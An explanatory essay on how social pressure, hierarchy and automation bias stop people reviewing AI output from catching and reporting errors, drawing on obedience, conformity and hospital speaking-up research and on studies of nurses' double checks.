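# Social pressure and hierarchy as reasons people fail to check AI systems at work

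## How a human check works and where social pressure enters

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, companies and public bodies use it where a mistake could cost money or injure someone, and some laws require it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, a set criterion or the law calls for it. Those people also have bosses and colleagues, so someone who spots a mistake may find it awkward, or dangerous to their career, to point it out.

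Suppose an insurance company uses an AI system to draft letters that accept or refuse claims. A junior claims handler compares each draft with the policy and the customer's file, then passes it to a senior manager, who approves it before it goes out. The handler and the manager are each a *human in the loop*, a person who must review, approve or be able to stop an AI system's output before it takes effect. Comparing the letter with the policy is a *verification step*, any act meant to catch an error before it does harm, such as checking a citation, a dose or a payment request. If the system recommends refusing a claim and the handler decides to pay it, that is an *override*, a human reviewer's decision to depart from the AI's recommendation.

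*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from looser arrangements in which a human "on the loop" watches and handles exceptions, or a human "over the loop" sets objectives and looks at overall results. Approving every decision is the strongest form of control and the slowest, and under a heavy workload it turns into rubber-stamping. Many workplaces also have a second person check the first reviewer's work. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool flags possible bleeding on a head scan, a radiologist reads the scan, and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues rightly count the channels of communication between the two radiologists as part of the safeguard, because the front-line radiologist's doubts don't protect patients if the senior radiologist never hears them.

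### Noticing, raising, heeding

The insurer's check stops an error only if three things happen in a row. The handler notices the error. He raises it, that is, he *speaks up*: he voices a doubt or objection to someone who could act on it, usually someone of higher rank. And the manager heeds him. Write *d* for the probability that the reviewer notices an error when there is one, *s* for the probability that a reviewer who has noticed it raises it, and *h* for the probability that the person in charge acts on an objection once she has heard it. Then

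share of errors stopped = *d* × *s* × *h*.

Each probability takes the previous step as given, so the multiplication holds even if the steps influence one another.

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the formula behaves. Let *d* = 0.8, *s* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.7. Out of 100 errors, the handler notices 80, raises 40 and gets 28 stopped. The other 72 reach customers. The largest group of these is the 40 errors he noticed but did not raise. He missed another 20, and the manager let the remaining 12 through after hearing his objection.

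| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Calculation | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 | 28% |
| Perfect noticing | 1 × 0.5 × 0.7 | 35% |
| Perfect speaking up | 0.8 × 1 × 0.7 | 56% |
| Perfect heeding | 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 | 40% |
| Two reviewers, fully independent | 1 − (0.72 × 0.72) | 48% |
| Two reviewers, one boss silences both on the same half of occasions | 0.5 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44) | 40% |

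In this office, software that made every error obvious would add seven percentage points. Getting the handler to report every error he notices would double the result. With other numbers, the order would change. If handlers noticed only 30% of errors and nearly always spoke up, money spent on helping them notice more would help most. The weakest step leaves the most room for improvement, and a company that has measured only one of the three steps can't tell which is weakest.

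A second reviewer helps less when the same social pressure silences both reviewers. One reviewer fails to stop 72% of errors. If a second reviewer's failures are independent of the first's, both fail on 0.72 × 0.72, or about 52%, and the pair stops 48%. Now suppose both report to the same manager, whose manner keeps them both silent on half of all occasions. On those occasions the pair stops nothing. On the rest, each reviewer notices 80% of errors and always speaks up, and the manager heeds 70% of objections, so each stops 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of errors and the pair stops about 81%. The average over all occasions is about 40%. This is lower than 48% because the reviewers are now silent on the same occasions, although each still speaks half the time. If the manager also heeds either both objections or neither, the figure drops to about 34%, and the second reviewer adds only six percentage points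 instead of twenty.

The usual safeguard against one reviewer copying another is an *independent double check*, in which a second person works out the answer without seeing the first person's, and someone then compares the two. This doesn't address pressure from a boss both reviewers fear, unless someone other than the boss and the two reviewers sees the comparison.

The formula is a simplification. It ignores false alarms, so a handler who objected to every letter would have a perfect *s* but be useless, and his manager would soon stop listening. The three quantities also affect each other over time. *Conflict in intensive care units*, a review of research on hospital teams, describes trainees who weigh both whether speaking up is safe and whether it is likely to work. A manager who dismisses objections therefore lowers *h* now and probably *s* later. She may also lower *d*, since few people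 search hard for problems they don't expect anyone to fix.

Some objections are also voiced but not recognised as objections. "Is that still the current flood clause?" is a *softened challenge*, an objection put as a hint or question that the listener can miss or ignore. The handler may believe he has raised the matter, while the manager may take it as a request for information, answer "I think so", and sign. People often hint like this because of an *authority gradient*, a term from aviation for a difference in rank or standing that makes it risky for one person to contradict another. *Facilitators and barriers influencing patient safety in Swedish hospitals* links authority gradients both to staff withholding information and to their adapting it to suit the recipient.

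People report that they sometimes notice a problem without raising it. In the staff survey *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals*, employees lower in the hierarchy reported having concerns about as often as their seniors, but speaking up less and holding back more.

### Why reviewers let errors through

A check can fail without any social pressure. A handler who has seen three hundred correct letters may skim the next one. This is *automation complacency*, which means monitoring a usually reliable machine less closely than its error rate warrants. He may also read in the draft that the policy excludes flood damage and not open the policy to confirm it. This is *automation bias*, which means accepting a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Both reduce *d*, and experiments have measured both.

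Another handler does open the policy, and thinks the clause looks wrong. But the manager, who has twenty years in the business, has already told the customer to expect a refusal, so he concludes that he must be misreading it. Psychologists call this *informational influence*, which means following others because we think they know better. If the manager is right in nineteen of twenty such disagreements, he is more likely to get any one letter right by deferring to her. But his check then adds nothing, because it counts her opinion twice. The problem is worse if she takes his sign-off as evidence that the letter is sound.

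A third handler is sure that the clause is wrong but says nothing, because the manager who writes his appraisal championed the AI system. This is *normative pressure*, which means following others because disagreeing is uncomfortable or may bring punishment. The motive can be mild, such as not wanting to spoil a pleasant working relationship. *Image concerns* are closely related worries about what one's choices, including the use or rejection of AI advice, signal to others. The handler has to guess whether an override will make him look diligent, arrogant or unable to work with the new tools.

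These causes need different remedies. An employer can reduce inattention by cutting the workload, training reviewers or having the system display how confident it is, although *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds the benefits of training and confidence scores inconsistent. If a handler honestly defers to his manager, it helps to tell him how often she is actually wrong, or to have him write down his own answer before he sees hers. These measures do little for a handler who is afraid to object. Training makes him more certain of an objection he is already keeping to himself. He needs different consequences, such as a manager who thanks people for objections, or a way to stop a letter without going through her. A promise that nobody will suffer for speaking up doesn't help the handler who honestly defers, because he isn't afraid.

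The company can't tell from its records which handler it has, because every failed check leaves the same entry, "reviewed and approved". Logging objections as well would not settle it. In the invented office above, handlers notice 80% of errors and raise half of those. In another office, careless but unafraid handlers might notice 40% and raise all of them. Both offices would log 40 objections and 28 stopped letters for every 100 errors, even though the first needs a less frightening boss and the second needs more attentive reviewers.

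A better method is to plant a known mistake, called a *seeded error*, in the workflow and measure whether reviewers catch and report it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write and test software, proposes tracking the catch rate for these errors and comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often it errs. Reviewers who never override a machine known to make mistakes are not actually checking its work. Seeded errors can reveal that review has become a formality, but they are less useful for explaining why. When nobody reports one, everyone may have missed it, or someone may have noticed it and said nothing. To find out which, the tester has to ask the reviewers in private what they saw.

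*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this empty ritual "fictional human oversight", an arrangement that keeps the appearance of human control although the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. Accounts of what reviewers need tend to focus on knowledge and powers. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) repeats a widely used list of four requirements: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (not being exhausted or drunk, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. The frightened handler does not fit neatly into that list. He has a button that stops the letter, knows the letter is wrong, is sober and wants to do his job well, but he is also afraid of losing that job.

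### Obedience and conformity in the laboratory

Two famous series of experiments lie behind most discussion of these pressures. Neither involved AI or professional reviewers.

Milgram (1963) told participants that they were helping to study how punishment affects learning, and ordered them to give another person electric shocks, rising in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The generator was fake and the victim was an accomplice. In the version that later became the usual point of comparison, 25 of 40 participants continued to the maximum shock. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions with 740 participants and found that 43.6% obeyed to the end, though the rate varied widely between versions. When the participant only read out the questions and somebody else pressed the switches, 37 of 40 continued to the end. When the experimenter left the room, 9 of 40 did. In a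 variant reported separately in *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965), two supposed fellow participants refused to continue, and only 4 of 40 participants obeyed to the end.

In most versions of the experiment, participants could hear the victim cry out, so they didn't have to detect the problem. The experiments therefore bear on what people do after they notice a problem, which in the insurer's office is the handler's decision to speak. Psychologists still disagree about why people carried on. Milgram thought that they slipped into an "agentic state", carrying out another person's orders without feeling fully responsible. Others think that they identified with the scientific purpose. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) defends Milgram's account but also describes a rival one, in which people dreaded confronting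 the experimenter. An average of 11.25% went to the end in versions where they could stop without a direct clash, compared with 54.61% in versions where they couldn't. If dread of the clash is the explanation, giving handlers a quiet way to halt a letter might help more than repeatedly reminding them to be brave.

The percentages don't transfer to offices. Haslam and colleagues note that many participants apparently doubted the set-up and that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people harder. But researchers have also found high obedience in the laboratory since the 1960s. In Grzyb and Dolinski's shorter, gentler version, which stopped at 150 volts, 36 of 40 participants in the classic role pressed every switch.

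Conformity is pressure from equals. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, asked students to pick which of three lines matched a fourth, a task people get wrong less than 1% of the time when working alone. He put each student in a group whose other members he had coached to give the same wrong answer aloud on 12 of 18 rounds. The 123 students went along with 36.8% of the wrong answers, although about a quarter of them never did. Students erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and adding more opponents made little difference. Since a single opponent had so little effect, a lone boss who silences a reviewer is relying on something other than numbers, most likely her rank or her reputation for knowing better.

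Students erred only a quarter as often when they had a single partner who answered truthfully. Even a dissenter who was more wrong than the majority reduced errors, to 9%, so part of the benefit came from seeing the unanimity broken. When the partner joined the majority after six rounds, students conformed about as much as if they had never had a partner. Errors rose less when he left the room, saying he had an appointment. A second reviewer can therefore help more than the table's independent pair suggests if his objection emboldens the first, but he can also help very little if he gives in when the manager disapproves.

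In interviews afterwards, Asch found both kinds of influence among people who had given the same wrong answers. Some had quickly decided "I am wrong, they are right." Others thought the disagreement revealed a defect in themselves that they had to hide, and a few didn't want to spoil his results. Some of those who held out had come to believe that the majority was correct but still reported what they saw because they felt that was their job, which is roughly what one would want from a reviewer. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask staff whether they give in to pressure.

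Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%. When they paid participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the rate fell to 25%, so most of the effect remained. The participants were students among strangers, and whether colleagues put more pressure on one another or tolerate dissent more easily is an open question.

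### Silence and safety in organisations

Colleagues have to keep working together, and keeping quiet can become a general habit. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) use the term *organisational silence* for employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems. Their shorter account, *Sounds of Silence*, traces it to a shared belief that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both. That belief can go beyond the facts, as when someone who voiced dissent later misses a promotion for unrelated reasons and colleagues blame the dissent. Managers may mistake the silence for agreement, and an unbroken run of approvals from junior reviewers can mislead them in the same way.

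Morrison and Milliken interviewed working MBA students, 85% of whom had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. When Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin asked employees why they had not raised concerns, they most often cited fear of a negative label and the damage it would do to valued relationships. The belief that speaking up would make no difference came third, according to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*, which puts the number of interviewees at 40. These small groups were recalling their own behaviour, so their answers help identify motives but are a poor basis for estimating how many errors go uncaught.

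Teams differ greatly in how safe their members feel speaking up, even within one organization. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defines *psychological safety* as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking, meaning that members trust the others not to embarrass, reject or punish them for speaking up. She distinguishes it from closeness, because disagreeing can be hardest in a tight-knit group. In her earlier research on drug errors, a nurse in one hospital team said "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", while a nurse in another team at the same hospital said "You get put on trial!" Across 51 teams in a manufacturing company, Edmondson found that those with more psychological safety also asked for help, sought feedback and talked about errors more. This is a correlation, and talking openly about errors may itself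 make a team feel safer.

People's willingness to object also depends on what the objection is about. *Conflict in intensive care units* cites a finding that 71% of trainees would raise a safety threat with a senior doctor, but only 20% would raise unprofessional behaviour. Pointing out a mistake in an AI system's draft could resemble either kind of objection. Most managers would see a wrong clause number as a plain error and want to hear about it, but a manager who chose the system or has already signed the letter can take the correction as criticism of herself.

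## Hospital simulations in which a superior gives a wrong order

The trainees who said they would raise a safety threat with a senior doctor were predicting their own behaviour. Experimenters have tested such predictions by having someone play a senior doctor and give a dangerous order, then watching whether the subordinate stops it. None of these experiments involved AI, but they are relevant to human review of AI because the experimenter knows that the order is wrong and can often find out whether the subordinate knew it too, which no one could learn from the insurer's approval log.

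### Two telephoned overdoses

The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 1966. As Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes it, a researcher calling himself Dr Smith phoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him, and told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug named Astroten. The label gave 10 mg as the maximum daily dose. The drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules forbade giving medication on a telephone order. Dr Smith said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived, in about ten minutes. Of the nurses, 21 set off to give the drug. A hidden observer stopped them before they reached the patient, and the pills were in fact sugar.

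Hofling's team also described the situation on paper to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 of them said they would refuse. Most of the 33 were students, and none of them was on the phone with an impatient doctor, so the comparison is rough, but it is still a good reason to distrust what people say they would do.

In interviews afterwards, about half of the nurses who complied said they hadn't noticed that the dose was over the limit. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, which looks more like informational influence than fear. Fear still played some part, since the nurses said that doctors often gave orders by phone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused. The 95% figure therefore overstates how often nurses knowingly gave a dangerous dose because they were afraid of a doctor.

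Eleven years later, Rank and Jacobson phoned 18 nurses with another overdose order. This time the caller used the name of a real physician the nurses knew, the drug was the common tranquilliser Valium, and the nurses could consult colleagues. Only two prepared to give the overdose. Both samples are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the share of nurses who complied runs from about 77% to nearly 100% in Hofling's study and from about 1% to 35% in Rank and Jacobson's.

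Rank and Jacobson concluded that nurses who know a drug's toxic effects and can talk to one another normally will not give an overdose just because a physician orders it. This is plausible because a nurse who has handed out Valium for years sees at once that the dose is too high and has less reason to suppose that the doctor knows something she doesn't. A colleague can confirm her suspicion and, like the truthful partner in Asch's experiments, spare her from being the only one to object. The doctor's familiar name could have made the order more credible, or made it easier to question by giving the nurse someone to ring back. But Simply Psychology rightly points out that all three conditions changed together, so nobody can say which mattered. A reviewer who knows the subject and sits next to another expert is in much the same position as the Valium nurses, while one who gets an unfamiliar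 AI output and a hurried call from the boss is closer to the nurses in Hofling's study.

### Trainees who knew better

A nurse who gives the wrong drug may have misread the label rather than deferred to a superior. *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013) reports a simulation in which the error could be recognised without any knowledge of pharmacology. At two universities in Ontario, residents (doctors training as specialists) took part in a simulated operation on a Jehovah's Witness, a member of a religious denomination that rejects blood transfusion, who had explicitly refused blood. During a crisis, the consultant anaesthetist told the resident to transfuse anyway. An actor played the consultant, but the researchers had introduced them as a new member of staff the residents could expect to work with in their next rotation. Most of the residents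 checked the blood and gave it.

Several critics objected that participants might have found the case ambiguous. Bould, Sutherland and colleagues answered in *In reply* (2015) that Canadian law lets a competent adult refuse blood, and that both universities teach residents that transfusing someone against their will is battery. Every participant but one, who had misheard the details, said they knew not to give blood. This is good evidence that the residents weren't ignorant of the rule, although they said it after the exercise, in debriefings and interviews, when few doctors would want to admit that they hadn't known the law. The excuse that seniors know more is also weaker here, because a consultant may know far more than a resident about blood loss but not about what this patient has agreed to.

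The researchers scored what each resident said on the six-level modified Advocacy-Inquiry Scale. *Advocacy* means stating one's concern, and *inquiry* means asking the superior to explain the decision. People who say nothing or only hint score lowest, and those who ask an isolated question, or state a concern once and then drop it, score around the middle. The top two levels are for explicit challenges. Second-year residents typically got no further than the middle, while final-year residents challenged effectively. Senior residents have more knowledge, standing and practice, so the difference has no single explanation. Practice probably accounts for some of it, since *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) found that residents did better after training in how to challenge a supervisor.

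Sydor's team also varied whether members of the operating team were formal and impersonal with each other or informal and friendly (Wong, 2015, *Using qualitative and mixed methodologies to explore hierarchy in the operating room*). The median scores were no different.

*Power and conflict* (Friedman, Hayter and Everett, 2015) tested whether a superior's manner affected how trainees objected to wrong decisions. In a simulated emergency, 34 trainees worked with a consultant, played by an actor, who made clearly wrong decisions about a patient's airway. Each trainee had four opportunities to object and was randomly assigned a consultant who was either strict and shut others out or open and included them. The median score for each trainee's best attempt at objecting was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one. If manner made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance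 about 6 times in 100, which narrowly misses the customary cut-off of 5 in 100.

A boss's manner may still matter despite this near miss. Scores ranged from 1 to 5 with the strict consultant and from 2.5 to 6 with the open one, a difference in the expected direction, and 34 people are too few to detect a modest effect reliably. Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues (2017), in *Errors During Resuscitation*, did find a link between manner and obedience. An actor playing a senior physician walked in on 48 teams resuscitating a simulated infant and ordered the wrong dose of a heart drug, to be given in the wrong way. Half the teams followed the order, and teams were more likely to follow it when the actor behaved more hierarchically. But the researchers rated the actors' manner from video instead of assigning it, so timid teams may have brought out bossier performances. Some teams may also not have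 known the right dose.

It is safer to conclude that a pleasant manner isn't enough, since the typical trainee facing the open consultant still reached only the middle of the scale. Interviews with 44 residents after the transfusion exercise suggest that deference is instilled during training, and a few friendly remarks from a stranger are unlikely to undo that. "It's embedded into you from day one of medical training," one resident said of the hierarchy. Another had come in early on the first day of residency to prepare the first patient's drugs. The consultant threw them in the rubbish and did not speak to the resident until after lunch. Residents at one of the two universities described a secret book in which they recorded how to behave with each consultant.

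The superior's gender made a difference in an experiment with 29 respiratory therapists, hospital staff who help patients breathe. Each therapist was randomly assigned to assist a male or a female anaesthetist who made clearly wrong decisions in a life-threatening airway crisis. Pattni, Bould and Hayter (2017), in *Gender, power and leadership*, found that the therapists were more likely to speak up to the woman and challenged her more assertively. The medical mistakes were the same in both cases, so ignorance of them can't easily explain the difference. The therapists may have been less afraid of a woman or less willing to credit her with expertise, but the scores don't show which. With so few participants, differences between the individual actors could also account for part of the result. One of the residents interviewed in Ontario thought that the subordinate's gender mattered too. She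 was five feet tall, and strongly believed that her seniors would take a six-foot man's opinion over hers even if both said the same thing.

*A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed record of people hesitating. The researchers sent 59 students training as respiratory therapists or paramedics, one at a time, to help an actor playing a senior doctor who was trying to put a breathing tube into a mannequin. The doctor kept trying while the patient's oxygen level fell, and dismissed questions and offers of help. Eventually 38 students challenged the doctor directly, but 21 never did. Two observers who studied the videos concluded that all the students had realised the patient was in danger. Almost all the students had read the falling oxygen level and heart rate aloud, which is better evidence that they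 noticed the problem than a recollection after a debriefing.

In half of the sessions, another actor played the patient's distraught sister, who questioned both the student and the doctor. Violato and colleagues expected the distraction to make students more obedient. But 17 of 20 student respiratory therapists challenged the doctor when the sister was in the room, and only 6 of 20 did when she was not. Most of the paramedic students challenged the doctor whether or not she was there. Her distress may have made the danger harder to ignore, or the students may have spoken up because they had someone besides the doctor to answer to. If the second explanation is right, social pressure can also help people object.

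### How people soften an objection

The 21 students who never challenged the doctor still made suggestions or asked questions four times on average, and read out the oxygen level five times. The students who did challenge him averaged three of each, but their sessions lasted about 77 seconds, compared with about two minutes for the others. Both groups therefore made these remarks at about the same rate per minute. They differed in whether anything they said amounted to telling the doctor to stop.

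The table sets some of the students' words beside an innocent meaning that a busy doctor could find in them.

| Form | Words a student used | What the doctor could take it for |
|---|---|---|
| Reading out a number | "heart rate is below 40" | Routine monitoring |
| Understatement, with oxygen at 74% | "I think that's a little low" | A minor observation |
| Question | "Shouldn't the laryngoscope go down her throat?" | A learner's question |
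| Offer of help | "do you need the bed higher or anything" | Courtesy |
| Direct challenge | "I think we'll have to stop you here" | Only a challenge |

A healthy person's oxygen level is usually 95% or more, so 74% is an emergency. The student who called it "a little low" had already heard the doctor say "we're good". The laryngoscope, the instrument used to see into the throat, was in the wrong place because the actor was unsure how to use it. The student noticed this obvious mistake but raised it as a question.

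Students could be polite and still challenge the doctor directly. One asked to stop the intubation because it would be in the patient's best interest, called the doctor "sir" and added "I hate to be pushy". Violato and colleagues counted this as a direct challenge, because the doctor could not answer it without deciding whether to stop. Several other students did almost nothing except read out the oxygen level, and the doctor could let each reading pass without deciding anything. A challenge is softened, rather than just courteous, if the superior can reply and carry on without reconsidering anything. An insurance handler who writes "Sorry to be a nuisance, but please don't send this until we've checked the flood clause" is being courteous, while "Interesting wording on the flood clause!" is a softened challenge because the superior can agree and send it anyway.

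Some people soften their objections on purpose. A hint that hides the disagreement may also fail to convey the danger. A resident in the transfusion exercise recalled deciding to speak in the form of a question "so that she doesn't think I'm challenging her". In an obstetrics simulation at the University of Ottawa, eight residents each saw a tracing of an unborn baby's heart that called for an urgent caesarean section, while the supervising doctor declined to act. Two used the same tactic. One wanted the supervisor to "come up with the decision on their own", and the other tried to convey the urgency without using words as explicit as "this baby might die".

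Other residents in the same exercise reported the clinical facts without trying to influence the decision, and some felt that this fulfilled their duty. The researchers called this *messaging*, as distinct from the *interpretive* approach of arranging the facts so that the supervisor would draw the right conclusion. A few residents described what the researchers called an *advocative* approach, which meant pressing openly for the operation, seeking a second opinion or starting to move the patient without the supervisor's agreement. These residents, one of whom said "I couldn't watch a baby die," spoke of the patient as their own responsibility.

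### The reasons people gave for yielding

Few of the residents gave only one kind of reason. In the obstetrics exercise, one wondered "maybe it's because I'm actually wrong. I am learning, right?", which is a clear example of informational influence. Another worried that a dispute "will affect my ability to get a job", which is normative pressure. A third did not want to discredit the supervisor in front of the patient. This motive is easy to overlook because it is considerate, but the resident was protecting the patient's confidence in the team at the expense of the patient's safety.

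Many residents also shifted responsibility to their superiors. In the transfusion exercise, one had pierced the bag of blood and hung it on the drip, but thought he hadn't really "given blood" because someone else had made the decision. Another said he cared most that regulators investigating a case would not find him ultimately responsible. The actor in the intubation experiment had a line to encourage this: "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here." Some students fell quiet and stepped back from the bed when they heard it. Others disputed it, and one replied that "we're all responsible for the patient's condition".

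It is unclear how much the line contributed. All 21 students who never challenged the doctor had heard it, but so had 28 of the 38 who did. The other ten objected before he could use it, so comparing students who heard the line with those who didn't would mostly compare slow objectors with quick ones. *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders* (Krackow and Blass, 1995) has a similar problem with cause and effect. The study sent questionnaires to 500 nurses, asking about the last time they had carried out or refused an order they thought might harm a patient. Nurses who had complied assigned responsibility for the potential harm differently from those who had refused, which fits Milgram's idea of the agentic state. But nurses who regretted complying also had reason to decide afterwards that someone else was responsible. One obstetrics resident who had failed to persuade the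 supervisor reasoned afterwards that the outcome would probably have been the same, which sounds more like consolation than a motive.

The researchers who interviewed the Ontario residents compared the five who had challenged the consultant most strongly with the five who had done so most weakly. They had the impression that the strong challengers thought more about what would happen to the patient, and the weak ones more about what would happen to themselves. Yet none of the interviews included an account of a resident suffering for forcefully challenging a superior. The residents did tell many stories of humiliation over smaller things, such as the discarded drugs, and these may have been enough to discourage them from speaking up.

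The interviewers suggested that residents also stay silent because silence rarely causes harm. Consultants are usually right, and other people and systems often catch their mistakes. A resident who says nothing therefore almost always avoids both bad consequences and an unpleasant scene. Someone who reviews a fairly reliable AI system for a fairly competent manager can likewise come to believe that silence is harmless, because it has been harmless hundreds of times.

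### Could something other than social pressure explain the results?

Ignorance of the error explains part of Hofling's result and perhaps some of Delaloye's. It explains little of the result in the transfusion study, where the residents said they knew the rule, or in the intubation study, where the students were reading out the evidence. In the airway experiments by Friedman's and Pattni's teams, trainees were randomly assigned to one kind of superior or another, so people who missed the error should be about equally common in both groups. Ignorance is therefore unlikely to explain a difference between the groups, but it could still affect the overall level of challenge, because a trainee who scored 3 may have been frightened or may have been asking a sincere question.

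Reasonable deference is harder to exclude. A junior who disagrees with a specialist is usually the one who is mistaken, and some residents defended the hierarchy on those grounds, pointing out that someone has to be in charge in a crisis. But thinking that the senior is probably right is not by itself a good reason to keep quiet. Let *q* be the probability that the senior is wrong, *H* the harm to the patient if a wrong decision goes ahead, and *D* the harm from pausing when the decision was right. As before, *h* is the probability that the senior heeds an objection. Let *C* be the price the junior pays for objecting, whether or not anyone listens. If all the harms are in the same units, and the junior gives the patient's interests the same weight as his own, objecting is worthwhile when

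*h* × [*q* × *H* − (1 − *q*) × *D*] > *C*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the senior is right nine times out of ten (*q* = 0.1), that the error would do 100 units of harm and that a pause would do 1. The bracket comes to 10 − 0.9 = 9.1, so a junior who thinks he is probably mistaken should still object for the patient's sake. If the senior heeds 70% of objections, he should accept a personal burden of up to about 6.4 units to object. If she heeds 10%, the limit falls to 0.9. Respect for expertise is therefore a poor excuse for silence when the danger is great and a pause would do little harm, unless objecting is also futile or a heavy burden on the junior. People often phrase objections as questions because this lowers the personal burden (*C*), but it also lowers the chance that the senior will heed them (*h*).

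The intubation experiment effectively fixed *h* near zero for anything less than a direct challenge, because the actor had instructions to brush off questions and suggestions. Some real doctors are more attentive, so some of the 21 students who only hinted would presumably have got through to them, and failing to challenge directly would not always have ended in disaster. The sessions were also short, with a flexible limit of two minutes. The person running a session could extend it for a student who seemed about to speak, but some of the 21 might still have challenged the actor directly if they had had more time. A reviewer who has all afternoon to read an AI-drafted letter is under less time pressure, but he also has more time to talk himself out of objecting.

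Participants may also have guessed that they were being tested. Violato and colleagues took unusual care to guard against this. They told the students that the research was about personality and learning, and before the simulation asked them to pick out familiar names from a list that included Milgram and Asch. Two students recognised Milgram, and both later challenged the doctor. A paramedic student with a psychology degree had guessed the study's real purpose, and the researchers excluded that student's data. People who suspect a test of speaking up will probably speak up more, so undetected suspicion would make participants seem more willing to challenge a superior than they ordinarily are.

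The artificial patient, by contrast, makes deference more likely. Everybody in a simulation knows that the mannequin can't die, but they may meet the superior again, as the residents in the transfusion exercise believed. Most of those residents said they would have done the same in an actual operation, but Hofling's questionnaire showed that such statements are poor evidence of what people do. Bould and colleagues also concede that a stressful scenario may have made the residents describe hierarchy more negatively. In the obstetrics simulation, participants treated the supervisor as the boss even though they knew her and she was only a fifth-year resident who was following a script. One explained, "At the end she's a staff," meaning a senior doctor.

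The obstetrics residents said the least realistic part was having nobody else to turn to. A real labour ward would have had a charge nurse, the senior nurse on the shift, whose opinion the doctors respect. "In real life, I would get someone else involved," one resident said. Hofling's nurses were also on their own, unlike Rank and Jacobson's. A simulation that leaves out colleagues may therefore overstate how often errors get through, provided that a colleague would be willing to check properly.

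## Observation and surveys of second checks in ordinary work

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them, which gives each nurse the colleague that Hofling's nurses lacked. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the original order and works out the dose herself. In what researchers call a *primed* check, the second nurse has an answer in mind before she looks, because the first has held up a syringe and said something like "ten milligrams, yes?"

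### How independent the checks are

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, counted how often nurses did each kind of check. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of an Australian children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

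| | Second check required | Second check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses that got a second check | 3,332 (3,296 primed, 36 independent) | 416 |
| Odds of an error with a second check, relative to without | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |
| Odds of a more severe potential error, relative to without | 0.86 (0.65 to 1.15) | 0.75 (0.57 to 0.99) |

Nurses completed a second check on 93.5% of the doses that required one, so an audit of the charts would have found few problems. But only 1% of those doses got an independent check.

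Westbrook and colleagues found no benefit from primed checks over single checks, which is a safer claim than their conclusion that there was none. The comparison group was small, since nurses left only 231 doses without a complete check, and the confidence interval runs from a one-third reduction in the odds of error to a one-fifth increase. The study also included only 36 independent checks, far too few to show whether they work.

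Optional checks were associated with fewer errors, perhaps because a nurse who asks for help when she is unsure probably listens to the answer. But the checks were not randomly assigned. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of 14 studies, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that nurses in this hospital were more likely to make an optional check when they weren't multitasking, and undistracted nurses may make fewer errors anyway.

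The wording of hospital policies may partly explain the lack of independence. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. Every policy required double checks for at least some drugs, and 63% said the check must be independent, but only 26% explained how to do that or why it mattered. Halligan and colleagues also surveyed the trusts' medication safety officers. Of the 48 who replied (a 39% response rate), only 4% thought that staff always followed the policy, while 29% chose "most of the time" and 33% "some of the time". One officer suspected that nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

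Nurses may also leave out the part of a check that takes the most thought. When Alsulami and colleagues (2014) observed 2,000 doses at a British children's hospital, nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but independently checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. An insurance handler who reads an AI system's draft before opening the customer's file is in much the same position as a primed nurse. He can confirm the name, date and policy number without forming his own view of whether the customer should be paid.

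### Whether a second check prevents errors

In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. One merely recorded how often nurses followed the policy. Another, by Härkänen and colleagues (2015), observed 1,058 medication administrations in a Finnish hospital and found that the odds of an error were less than half as high when nurses double-checked.

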